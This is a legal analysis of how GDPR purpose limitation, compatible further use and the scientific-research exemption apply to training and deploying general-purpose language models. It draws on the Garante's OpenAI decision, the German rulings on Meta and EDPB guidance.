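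The phrase "generate text" in the list technically covers these abilities, because a model plays a game or operates a computer by producing text that other software turns into moves or commands. But read this way, the phrase covers everything a language model could ever do, and the rest of the list is superfluous. A purpose must also be explicit enough for the people concerned to understand, and someone who reads that a model writes emails and reports will not conclude that it can work on a computer for hours without supervision. A developer that writes its statement in December 2026 should add this ability, which is now easy to foresee.

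It is harder to decide whether "computer code" covers finding vulnerabilities. The sample lists code with emails and letters as text that the model generates. Finding a flaw in somebody else's program is analysis, so it falls outside the ordinary meaning of those words. The sample also includes answering questions and making corrections, which probably cover a programmer who asks the model whether his own function is safe or asks it to repair the function.

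They poorly describe a model that can search unfamiliar software and find a way in by itself. The recommendation to name the riskiest capabilities would also achieve little if a developer could include this one under "computer code". The better view is that it needs its own entry. Still, leaving it out does little harm to the forum authors, so a data protection regulator would have much less reason to pursue the omission than a computer security regulator would.

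The omission of trait inference is more serious, even though a developer could say that guessing a writer's age is a kind of text classification, which is in the sample. The CNIL's sample for voice recognition explicitly names age and gender, although a developer could have called those classification too. There is no good reason to tell people that a model may guess their age from their voice but not that it may guess it from their writing.

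### What a long list can still control

The most serious objection to capability lists is that, like any broad purpose, they exclude almost no data. For example, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI told the Italian regulator it could not rule out personal information in advance, because its models needed such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. More than 99% of OpenAI's pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages.

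OpenAI filtered these data to remove hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly compile personal information. But the same filters could be used for almost any language model, whatever capabilities its developer had listed. Much of the EDPB's advice on scraping also doesn't depend on the model's purpose. For example, the EDPB advises developers to exclude sites used mainly by minors and sites that use technical measures to keep scrapers out.

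The objection to the lists is largely correct about data selection, because a list limits what a developer can collect only if it is short, and an honest list for a general-purpose model is long. Defenders of the lists can point to other parts of the same advice, where the EDPB expects a developer to decide before scraping which data it needs, set precise collection criteria, and filter out categories such as bank transactions and locations where they are unnecessary. The developer needs a purpose to do any of this. If it had listed only programming and technical questions, it could not easily have justified scraping a forum about illness.

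The lists are more useful for disclosure. Someone who has written about her depression on a forum learns from the fuller statement that the model may be able to infer people's health from their writing style. She can then object to the processing under Article 21, which applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interests. A purpose stated only as "development of a generative AI model" would give her no reason to look further. Regulators can also compare a list with what was publicly known when the developer wrote it, and ask why an item is missing.

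A published statement of purpose only helps people who find it. The EDPB discusses a developer that collects up to 20 years of material from social media and forums, without direct identifiers. It accepts that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so most forum authors will never receive a notice and would have to look for the published one. The ICO observed in 2024 that many developers who rely on scraped data were not meeting even their basic duties to inform people.

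Listing capabilities in a purpose statement creates a further risk. A developer that names trait inference might later claim that it announced this as a purpose and may therefore sell the service to insurers. But warning people about a capability is different from reserving the right to use it. The CNIL's formula does not separate the two. The fuller statement is meant to, by distinguishing what the company expects the model to do from what the model "may also become able" to do. Regulators could remove the ambiguity by requiring developers to list unwanted capabilities under their own heading, as risks.

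### OpenAI's purposes before the Italian regulator and a court

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has examined the purposes that OpenAI published. Its investigation began after a bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante assessed OpenAI's privacy policy, as updated on 14 March 2023, which listed six groups of purposes for users' data, including to "provide, administer, maintain, improve and/or analyze the Services", to "conduct research" and to "develop new programs and services". The policy gave no information to people who did not use ChatGPT but whose writing OpenAI had collected from the internet for training.

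OpenAI argued that the stated purposes of "improvement" and "research" covered training its models on conversations. It added that a pop-up had told users that its trainers might review what they wrote, and that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other documents about its work. The Garante rejected these arguments. It reasoned that online services routinely say they use data to improve themselves, so readers would not connect "improvement" with something as new as training a generative model. It also thought readers would not guess that "research" meant AI research. The pop-up could supplement the privacy policy but not replace it, and ordinary people had no reason to look for technical papers.

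OpenAI's wording would have fallen short under all three approaches. "Improve the Services" is very close to "development and improvement of an AI system", which the CNIL rejected. It mentions neither the type of model nor any functionality, both of which the EDPB would expect to see. It also combines running an application with training a model, which the ICO wants developers to keep separate.

The Garante also criticised OpenAI for attaching its whole list of purposes to all the data it collected. In the Garante's view, each purpose should have had its own categories of data. For instance, OpenAI needed only users' names and contact details to communicate with them. The French formula doesn't require this matching of data to purposes. Such a requirement is sensible for account details, payment records and conversations, which a company uses for different things. It would be much harder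 to apply to pretraining, where the same post about a recipe may contribute to translation, summarising and an ability that nobody has discovered yet.

OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and had neither planned nor expected a major consumer service. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the company's decision to offer a service is what matters, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the whole world from the first day. OpenAI could not show that it had settled on a legal basis for the training before the launch, since it completed the first draft of its assessment in February 2023. The Garante did not accept OpenAI's surprise as an excuse, although OpenAI was surprised by ChatGPT's popularity and not by an unexpected capability of the model.

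The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had broken the rules on transparency, legal basis, reporting data breaches and protecting children, and had not properly carried out an earlier order. It did not find a breach of Article 5(1)(b), so although the decision is good evidence of how a regulator reads vague purposes, it does not settle how specific a purpose must be.

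On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator took on that role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing, including the question of whether legitimate interests could justify the training at all, and kept those it considered complete. The court found no legal basis for this division and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

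The Tribunale di Roma did not decide OpenAI's nine other grounds, which included a challenge to the findings on its privacy policy. The Garante's criticisms of the wording therefore lost their legal effect without any judge considering whether they were right. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Christakis and Monga find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap around the launch of AI services. A company outside the EU could launch a model with a poor statement of purpose, set up an Irish subsidiary while another regulator is investigating, and have the case moved to the Irish regulator partway through. The company would still have to answer to that regulator.

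The Garante has continued to pursue developers over what they tell people. In July 2026 it imposed a €158,000 fine on the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) reports that the violations included shortcomings in the privacy notice and a late assessment of the risks to people's data.

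## How a new use or a newly found capability is tested for compatibility

No purpose statement will cover everything a developer later wants to do with a general-purpose model. The forum developer now has a model that can find security flaws and infer people's traits, and its sales staff want to sell both abilities as services. Whether the company may use the forum posts for these new purposes depends on the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The test applies only if someone processes personal data for the new purpose, which selling access to a finished model does not always involve.

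### When a controller has to run the test

The controller first compares what it now wants to do with the purpose it stated. If the new activity falls within that purpose, the compatibility test in Article 6(4) does not apply. A company that said it would train "language models" could train ten of them on the same posts without having to apply the test. General-purpose models therefore weaken the constraint that Biega and Finck see in compatible use, because few purposes count as new when the stated purpose covers a long list of capabilities.

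A controller can skip the test for a new purpose if the person concerned consents to that purpose, or if an EU or national law permits it to protect an important public interest, such as the prevention of crime. A developer that scraped forums rarely knows how to contact the people who posted there, so it will seldom have their consent. The GDPR also presumes, under certain conditions, that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose.

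In all other cases, the controller has to weigh at least five factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal things like health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

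The controller makes this assessment itself, and must be able to justify it if a regulator asks.

A new use that passes the compatibility test may still need its own legal basis. Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that the original basis is enough, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took the view in 2025 that Article 6(4) does not by itself permit further processing. A cautious developer would make sure that the new processing also has one of the six legal bases.

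### Weighing the factors

The factors come largely from the Article 29 Working Party's Opinion 03/2013, which interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced. The Working Party asked legislators to write them into the future regulation (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2013). It listed four factors because it combined the nature of the data and the consequences into one. It also preferred to consider how people would understand the two purposes in context, not just how they were worded.

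In assessing the link between the original purpose and a new one, the Working Party considers the new purpose harder to justify the further it is from the original. A purpose that was implied in the original, or is a logical next step from it, has a good chance of passing the compatibility test.

The context in which data was collected matters because it affects what people could reasonably expect. A surprising use is more likely to be incompatible, particularly if people had little choice about handing over their data. The ICO calls reasonable expectations a key factor when a developer reuses training data, and assesses them as they stood when the processing began. It thinks the assessment may be easier for organisations that deal directly with the people whose data they use. Other developers could raise awareness through public campaigns and prominent privacy information.

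For scraped data, the date used to judge people's expectations makes a large difference. Suppose someone posted about her debts in 2011 and a developer began processing the post when it scraped it in 2025. By then, many people had heard that companies train AI on web pages, but hardly anyone could have expected this in 2011, when she decided what to write. Using the later date helps developers, because her expectations can change after she posts without her doing anything.

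A new purpose is less likely to be compatible if the data are sensitive or the consequences for people are harmful. The Working Party also counted uncertain consequences against the controller, which makes it harder to justify using a newly found capability. For example, a developer that does not know how accurately its model infers illnesses cannot easily argue that the effects on people will be small.

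Safeguards can make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the compatibility assessment. The Working Party distinguished organisations that analyse data to find general trends from those that want to learn about particular individuals and make decisions about them. An organisation looking for trends can keep its analysis separate from any decisions about the people in the data. An organisation that wants to profile its customers will almost always need their consent. In one of the opinion's examples, the Working Party considered it incompatible for a shop to use a secret algorithm to work out from purchases which customers are pregnant.

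Developers pretrain models mostly to find general patterns. The forum developer wants its model to learn how people write about cooking, and has no interest in any particular cook. Trait inference also starts from general patterns, but it becomes profiling as soon as someone applies it to an identifiable writer.

### If the new purpose is incompatible

A controller whose new purpose fails the test has to obtain consent, find a law that permits the processing, or abandon the plan. The Working Party rejected the idea that a controller could justify an incompatible purpose merely by identifying another legitimate interest. The ICO is less strict in its advice to AI developers. It says that the controller "will need to establish a new, separate purpose", but does not explain when the controller may use the old data for it.

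A developer that scraped its data may be able to avoid the compatibility test by scraping it again. The forum developer could delete its copy of the posts, publish a notice that names the new purpose, and scrape the same forums again. It would then have collected the data for the new purpose, so there would be no earlier purpose to compare it with. It would still have to inform people and pass the balancing test, and it would lose any posts that users had since removed. A regulator might treat this as evasion, but Article 6(4) does not expressly prevent it.

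A social network cannot do the same with posts its users entrusted to it years ago. The compatibility rule therefore restricts a company that deals directly with people more than one that copies their posts from outside. This is hard to defend, because people know far less about the company doing the copying.

### Training, fine-tuning, deployment and discovery

Four different events can look like a new use of old data. They do not all involve further processing.

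| Event | Personal data involved | Does Article 6(4) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a second model on the same posts | The posts | Yes, if the purpose is new |
| Fine-tuning the model | The fine-tuning material, and any personal data in the model | Yes, if the controller collected them for something else |
| Deploying the model for a new use | What users enter and receive, and any personal data in the model | To the training data, only if some remain in the model |
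| Discovering a capability | None, unless the tests use personal data | No |

**Training a second model** is the simplest case because the developer reuses the posts themselves. The ICO says that developers who do this must consider whether training the new model is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. If the forum developer trains a larger version of its chatbot, it can reasonably say the purpose is the same. A model that rates job applicants' personalities would have a new purpose, one that has little to do with answering questions or writing code.

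Fine-tuning usually brings in other data. A bank might fine-tune the model on account holders' letters, which it collected to run their accounts. Training the model to draft replies to similar letters is closely linked to that purpose. Training it to predict from a customer's tone who will miss a loan payment is much less closely linked, and could lead the bank to refuse the customer a loan. The bank has to test its use of the letters for compatibility, whatever the developer said about the forum posts.

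The compatibility test for deployment covers the forum posts only if the model still contains personal data from them. The text that users enter has its own controller and purpose, so it needs to be considered separately.

Discovering that a model has a new capability is not further processing, because Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as operations on personal data. The company also has not adopted a new purpose by making the discovery, since it may decide never to use the capability.

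To test how well the model infers illnesses, the company needs texts by people whose health it knows about. If it takes them from the forum posts, it is using those posts again. This use would probably be compatible with the original purpose, because checking a model for risks is closely linked to building it, but the company would still need an exception to the ban on processing health data.

A discovery can also have legal consequences without a change of purpose. If a controller has had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people), Article 35(11) requires it to review the assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes. A developer that learns its model can infer illnesses should therefore review its safeguards, even if nobody plans to sell that ability.

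### Whether the model contains personal data

A language model stores parameters rather than a copy of its training text, but it may reproduce a passage almost word for word if training has made one particular continuation very likely. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, notes that researchers have extracted training data, including software code and people's contact details, from models such as GPT-2, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude.

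Regulators have disagreed about what this means. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. That December, the EDPB rejected any general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. It judges whether the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant by considering every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support this, such as records of how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resisted extraction attempts.

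The EDPB excluded the compatibility of purposes from the scope of the same opinion, although it recognised that Article 6(4) could be relevant to AI models. Developers therefore have detailed advice on whether a model contains personal data, but if it does, they have no equivalent advice on whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add a general method for deciding whether data are anonymous. They are still a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In simplified terms, the method's three criteria are that nobody should be able to isolate one individual's record, link it to other data about that individual, or infer information about the individual from it.

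The forum model might fail all three criteria. Suppose a user enters a forum author's username and the opening of one of her posts, and the model completes it with an accurate account of her illness and the name of her town. The user has isolated one person's information, can link it to a local directory, and may infer who she is. If the illness is invented, the answer does not help to identify her, because the EDPB looks for results precise and reliable enough to distinguish someone and treat her differently. The false claim could still harm her if people believed it. Even when a model fails a criterion, the EDPB expects further analysis.

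Under the draft, whether data are personal can also differ from one organisation to another. In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends patient records to an independent research institute. The records do not identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides how to use them, so it assesses from its own position whether they are personal data. By the same reasoning, a model might be anonymous for a law firm that can only query it through a filtered service, but not for the developer, which has the parameters and perhaps the original posts.

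If the developer publishes the parameters, anonymity becomes harder to show. The guidelines cite an EU court case about a press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because they were among the release's intended readers. Anyone can download a published model, including researchers who specialise in extracting training data.

Article 6(4) places no limit on new uses of an anonymous model, as long as running it involves no other personal data. The EDPB adds that, in that case, even unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of operating the model. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation, which protects the forum authors from having their posts repeated. But an anonymous model keeps its other abilities, such as finding software flaws and inferring traits from any text a user supplies.

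An employer might paste a job applicant's cover letter into such a model to find out whether she is ill. She sent the letter to get a job, so the compatibility test in Article 6(4) applies to the employer's new use of her personal data. Responsibility for checking whether trait inference is lawful has moved from one developer to thousands of customers, many of whom will never have heard of the test.

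### The forum model's two abilities

Suppose extraction tests show that the forum model contains personal data. The developer wants to sell one service that checks software for security flaws and another that infers people's age and health from their writing and reports them to insurers.

| Factor | Security checks | Trait reports for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close to writing code | Very weak |
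| Context | Programmers shared code for others to use | Authors wrote under usernames, often to stay unknown |
| Nature of the data | Mostly technical | Partly about health |
| Consequences for the people concerned | Slight | Higher premiums or refusal of cover |
| Safeguards | Filters against repeating posts | Few that would leave the service useful |
| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible |

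The security service passes because its purpose is closely linked to the original one. The original notice mentioned writing code, and checking code is a natural extension of that. The consequences also look minor, because Article 6(4) counts only those for data subjects, the people the data are about. Harm to a hospital that loses its computer systems to an attacker using the model generally does not count. A potentially dangerous service can therefore pass easily, although the consequences would weigh more heavily if it helped attackers break into the forum authors' own accounts.

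When a new use involves health, the nature of the data is the deciding factor. The EU Court of Justice treats information as health data if someone can deduce a person's state of health from it. A post about cooking can therefore become health data when the company uses it to conclude that the person who wrote it has diabetes. The company would then need an exception to Article 9, such as explicit consent, even if it had assessed the new use as compatible.

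Age is not a special category of data, so the consequences matter more. Selling estimates of people's ages to insurers could cost those people money, which weighs against compatibility. But the developer could also use the same ability on messages typed into its chatbot, to switch on protections for children. It collected those messages to run the chatbot, and making the chatbot safer is closely linked to that purpose. This use would probably be compatible if the developer told users about it and let adults correct a wrong guess.

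### Meta's training on public posts

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. People had shared these posts to communicate with others, often long before Meta planned to train a language model, so the compatibility test seemed clearly to apply.

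The court did not apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Meta had not relied on it, and the consumer organisation had focused on other objections. The judges instead asked whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The ruling is still useful because the balancing test for legitimate interests considers many of the same factors.

Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft texts, and that it needed the posts to adapt the assistant to regional customs. The court found this purpose precise enough. Pesch objects that the judgment never mentions Llama, Meta's general-purpose model, which other organisations could use for decisions about hiring or public services. The criticism is only partly fair, because the judges did recognise that Meta was developing independent models open to everyone. They considered this when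 they discussed users' expectations but largely ignored it when they discussed the risks.

The court held that users who posted after 26 June 2024, the date on which Meta had originally said it would begin training, should have expected their posts to be used, but that those who posted earlier could not have. Training an independent model went far beyond the ordinary product improvements that earlier users might have anticipated. The court also held that other companies' habit of scraping the web did not determine what people could reasonably expect.

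The older posts still passed because of the safeguards. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and Meta removed some identifying details from the training data. People who appeared in someone else's posts had no such choice, but the court considered the intrusion on them fairly small.

The judges weighed only the consequences of the training. They thought that later harms, such as disinformation and manipulation, were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could take action over them separately. The Working Party's approach, under which uncertainty counts against the controller, is better suited to general-purpose models, because by the time a harmful capability comes to light, the developer cannot easily remove what the model has already learned from a particular person's posts. The court itself accepted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to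 a limited extent.

The most contested part of the ruling concerns Article 9. The court accepted that the posts would include sensitive data about people who had not published the information themselves. It held that Article 9's prohibition would apply to such data only once the person asked Meta to remove the data. It took this idea from an EU ruling on search engines. The court left open whether the EU Court of Justice would have to decide the point in full proceedings.

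The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), considered the reasons for the decision important for any company that wants to train AI on customer data.

Meta began training on 27 May 2025. Pesch, citing two people who attended the hearing, reports that Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had told the court he would start an urgent procedure against the company. Fuchs dropped the plan after the ruling, but told Computer Weekly that he expected the EU Court of Justice to eventually decide the matter.

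A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then tried to stop the training in another German court. In August 2025, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application because SOMI had waited too long, but the judges also commented on the substance. Meta had conceded that its model might occasionally output personal data about private individuals, so they reasoned that the model must contain that data. They also thought Meta was very probably breaching Article 9 where posts revealed sensitive information about people who were not registered users. These comments did not affect the outcome, but they are hard to reconcile with the Cologne court's view of Article 9.

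A Cologne court was stricter about advertising. It relied on Article 9 to bar Snap from using conversations with its My AI chatbot to target advertisements, according to *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026). The difference from the Meta ruling is consistent with the Working Party's distinction between general patterns and individuals, since Meta wanted to learn how Germans write, whereas targeted advertising depends on what a particular user has said.

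### The tests in the UK, California and South Korea

Section 71 of the Data (Use and Access) Act moved the compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. The five factors are almost unchanged. Parliament added a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, including responding to emergencies, detecting crime and collecting tax, but AI development is not on it. If a controller collected data with someone's consent, it can no longer rely on the five factors and will normally need new consent.

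The Act also settles two points that remain less clear in the EU. Compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, so a developer always needs a legal basis too. The Act also requires the new purpose to be compared with the one for which the *same controller* collected the data. A bank that obtains a model containing forum posts would therefore compare a new purpose with its own original purpose, not the developer's.

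California gives consumers' reasonable expectations a more central role. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act require a business to consider what consumers expected when it collected their information, what the new purpose is, and how strong the link between the two is. Those expectations depend partly on the business's relationship with the consumer and how clearly it disclosed its purposes. In one example from the regulations, a company that stores customers' files in the cloud uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The company would need consent because the link is weak. The example resembles training a general-purpose model on files that people uploaded only for safekeeping.

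But the Californian statute excludes much publicly available information, including information that consumers have lawfully made available to the general public, so the test would not cover many of the forum posts. Since 2025, the statute has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This is simpler than the EDPB's approach, which depends on how likely such an output is.

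South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act allows a controller to use data without new consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. The factors include whether people could have foreseen the new use, whether it would unfairly harm their interests, and whether the controller has taken precautions such as encryption. The security service would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, while the reports for insurers would probably fail on both foreseeability and harm. In 2025, members of the National Assembly proposed a special rule that would let companies use lawfully collected personal data to develop AI models, even if this falls outside the original purpose, provided the data protection commission approved. The commission would examine the project before training began, whereas under Article 6(4) the developer assesses its own plans.

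## When scientific research is excused from stating or keeping to a purpose

A controller whose new purpose is scientific research does not have to run the compatibility test. Researchers may also state their purpose less precisely than other controllers, because they often cannot tell at the outset where their work will lead. Developers of general-purpose models have a similar problem, which gives them a reason to describe training as research. European regulators accept that companies can do scientific research, but their criteria for recognising it differ. The EU's AI Act has separate exclusions for research, with their own conditions.

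### A less precise purpose

Researchers still have to state a purpose, but the CNIL accepts that it may be less precise than usual or partly open at first. The CNIL suggests that researchers clarify the purpose as the project progresses.

The EDPB deals with the problem mainly in its advice on consent. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) allow people to give "broad consent" to a whole area of research before anyone has planned the individual projects. The controller has to name a field, such as cancer research or criminology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments found through genetics. Asking for consent to "scientific research" is not enough. The controller should also add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. In one example, a network of university hospitals asks patients to consent to future research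 in a range of medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project, a website describes each one, and after five years the hospitals have to ask again before they add new data.

Broad consent does not help the forum developer, which has no contact with the people whose posts it scraped. The French concession is not limited to consent, so it could in principle cover scraped posts. But the EDPB's examples, such as criminology, suggest that a research area should be fairly narrow. "How people describe illness online" is comparable to criminology, but "artificial intelligence" would cover nearly anything a developer might do with the posts.

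The EDPB similarly allows a controller to keep data for future research after achieving the original purpose, but the controller must specify at least the area of research, and the future projects must be reasonably foreseeable in that field. It must also regularly review whether it still needs the data. A developer therefore cannot keep an archive of forum posts indefinitely in case somebody wants to study them.

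### Reuse without the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR presumes that further processing for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller adopts the safeguards required by Article 89(1). These could include replacing names with codes or limiting who can see the data. The controller then does not have to assess compatibility using the five factors in Article 6(4).

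The EDPB gives the example of a private institute that collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. The institute later wants to use the posts to build an app that helps people spell in the dialect, so that it can study how their writing improves. The institute doesn't need to run the compatibility test. A company that passes customer data to a university for the university's own research doesn't need to run it either, and neither does the university.

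A controller that benefits from the presumption still needs a legal basis. If it relied on legitimate interests for the original processing, it can often rely on them again, and the EDPB gives research significant weight in the balancing test. If the original basis was consent, the controller will often need new consent, because people consented to a specific purpose. Health data also require an exception under Article 9. The EDPB discusses three: explicit consent, a law that authorises the research, and data that the person has manifestly made public, for example on social media. The forum developer might rely on the third exception for what an author openly wrote about her own depression, but not for what she wrote about her brother's.

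The presumption applies only when data move into research. A controller that collected data for research and wants to use them commercially has to run the compatibility test. For example, the forum developer could give its posts to a research team studying how people describe symptoms without running the test. But if the team had collected the posts for that study and the developer then wanted to train its chatbot on them, the developer would have to justify the change. Otherwise, a company could collect data under the easier rules for researchers and then sell products based on them.

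The EDPB does allow companies to make commercial use of the results of research, which are usually easy to separate from the data. A drug company, for example, can sell a medicine without handing over the medical records of the patients in its trials. A language model is a harder case because it is a result of the research and may also contain personal data from it. If it does contain personal data, selling it requires a compatibility assessment. Otherwise, a company could train a model for research and then sell it without one.

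A controller can have several purposes when it collects data, and the EDPB treats each of them as a primary purpose. A company that planned all along to sell the model therefore had a commercial purpose from the start and should have specified it, even if it also collected the data for research. A regulator would need evidence of those plans, such as a budget that includes expected sales revenue.

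### How regulators recognise genuine research

Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad reading of scientific research, which includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB adds that the term may not be stretched beyond its common meaning, and proposes six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- **Method.** The researchers work systematically, normally by testing a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
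- **Ethics.** They follow the ethical standards of their field.
- **Verifiability and transparency.** Others can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, and the researchers share the results, subject to legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
- **Independence.** Qualified researchers choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish. They may work for a company.
- **Objective.** The research aims to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also serve commercial interests.
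- **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

An activity that meets all six factors is presumed to be research. If it meets only some of them, the controller has to show why it should still qualify, and the more factors the activity meets, the stronger the case. In one of the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial qualifies because independent researchers run it under an approved plan and publish what they find. A retailer's study of its online customers does not qualify, because marketing staff carry it out, nobody outside the company sees the results, and the only aim is to sell more. The EDPB's factsheet on the guidelines, *Scientific research* (2026), advises organisations to ask whether their project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

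The CNIL uses a different test for scientific research. It may presume that a university, or a project paid for by the French national research agency, is doing research when it builds a training dataset. Private research without public funding should normally meet five criteria: it should be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The CNIL bases these criteria on the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for collecting statistics on research and development. If a project misses one of them, the CNIL expects a case-by-case analysis. Its example of an AI project that could qualify is a proof of concept, documented for publication, to show that machine learning can be robust with less training data.

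The French criteria do not require independence, which makes them easier for a company's own laboratory to meet. They do require uncertainty, which the EDPB does not. That requirement could matter for pretraining, because only some of a model's properties are hard to forecast. A company that trains a model mainly to reach a predicted level of performance has a weaker claim to uncertainty than one that wants to find out which abilities emerge.

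### Pretraining, safety evaluations and interpretability

The EDPB's only example about AI research involves a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, that wants to study bias in generative AI models. It partners with a university faculty and applies to a foundation that funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. The university's ethics board examines the plan, and the two publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. It matches the project to five of the six factors but doesn't separately discuss the sixth, contribution to knowledge.

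The example leaves open how the factors apply to training a model. The table gives a likely assessment of three kinds of work in an AI company.

| Factor | Commercial pretraining | Safety evaluation of a finished model | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Arguable | Met if there is a test plan | Usually met |
| Ethics | Depends on review | Depends on review | Depends on review |
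| Verifiability and transparency | Usually not met | Met if others can check the results | Met if published |
| Independence | Doubtful | Stronger with outside testers | Depends on freedom to publish |
| Objective | Mainly commercial | Mixed | General knowledge |
| Contribution | Often met | Met if the tests are new | Usually met |
| Likely result | Not research | Research if run as a study | Research |

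**Commercial pretraining** has the most difficulty meeting the standards of transparency and independence. Developers of commercial models often keep their training data, parameters and methods secret. The EDPB accepts trade secrets as a reason to withhold some results, but if a company withholds nearly everything, nobody else can check its conclusions. Even excellent scientists on its staff usually can't choose to train a different model from the one the company intends to sell, or to publish how they built it.

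The developer has a better argument on method. *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (Manab, 2026), a doctoral researcher's response to the EDPB's consultation, points out that developers generally organise pretraining around maximising capability, not around a testable hypothesis. But a developer that trains a large model to check a forecast from scaling laws is testing a hypothesis. If it published the study in enough detail for others to repeat it, the training runs for that study could well qualify as scientific research. The much longer run that produces the company's next chatbot would not qualify merely because the same team carried it out.

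Some large models are clearly research projects. Manab mentions Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned to predict and study human behaviour, using 10 million choices people made in 160 published psychology experiments. Training a model was their research method, as a questionnaire might be for another psychologist. A model's size and training technique therefore cannot determine whether it counts as scientific research.

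Whether a safety evaluation counts as research depends largely on how the company organises the work. Suppose the forum developer wants to know how accurately its model infers illnesses from writing style. It has a good claim to be doing research if it writes a test plan, obtains ethical review, lets outside researchers choose the questions and publishes the error rates. If its product team runs the same evaluation the week before launch and doesn't publish the results, the work is closer to quality control, though it would probably still pass the ordinary compatibility test.

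Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities may have good reason not to publish everything, since a paper explaining exactly how a model broke into a computer system could help attackers. The EDPB mentions intellectual property and trade secrets as legitimate limits on sharing, but does not present them as the only ones. Withholding the details of an attack should therefore not disqualify a study, particularly if the evaluators share those details with a few people who can check the work.

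**Interpretability research**, which studies how a model works internally, fits the factors best. A researcher might run posts through the forum model, record its internal activity, and look for patterns that appear when it predicts that an author has diabetes. The aim is to understand the model, and other researchers can try to reproduce the finding. The company can use the published finding freely, but if it later fine-tunes its chatbot on posts that the researchers collected and labelled for the study, it is using research data for a product and has to run the compatibility test.

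### Objections to the EDPB's draft

The EDPB (2026) asked for comments on the draft by 25 June 2026 and has not yet adopted a final version. Some respondents thought the six factors were too broad, and others thought they would exclude genuine research.

Manab argues in his comment that the EDPB left out the most important case, because the start-up in its example studies bias and does not train a model on personal data. He wants the EDPB to add a worked example about a commercial developer and use it to explain whether a company that both trains and sells a model can be independent, and whether keeping a dataset for constant retraining counts as keeping it for research. He also reports that developers in several jurisdictions have already argued that training is research or something close to it, though he does not name them.

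Manab also objects that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. An ethics board may confirm that a company treats participants properly without asking whether the company chose its questions to make its product look good. This is a fair criticism of the start-up example, because the university and the foundation's conditions provide some independence, but the EDPB does not ask who decided which kinds of bias to study. Manab suggests requiring particularly strong evidence of independence in borderline cases, which would address the problem without excluding all company research.

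Manab also objects that a controller assesses its research status once and never has to reassess it. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Its April 2026 statement of principles contains no such promise. Manab argues that a regulator could judge OpenAI's independence differently in 2018 and 2026, and that no single moment marks the change from research to commerce, but does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the GDPR.

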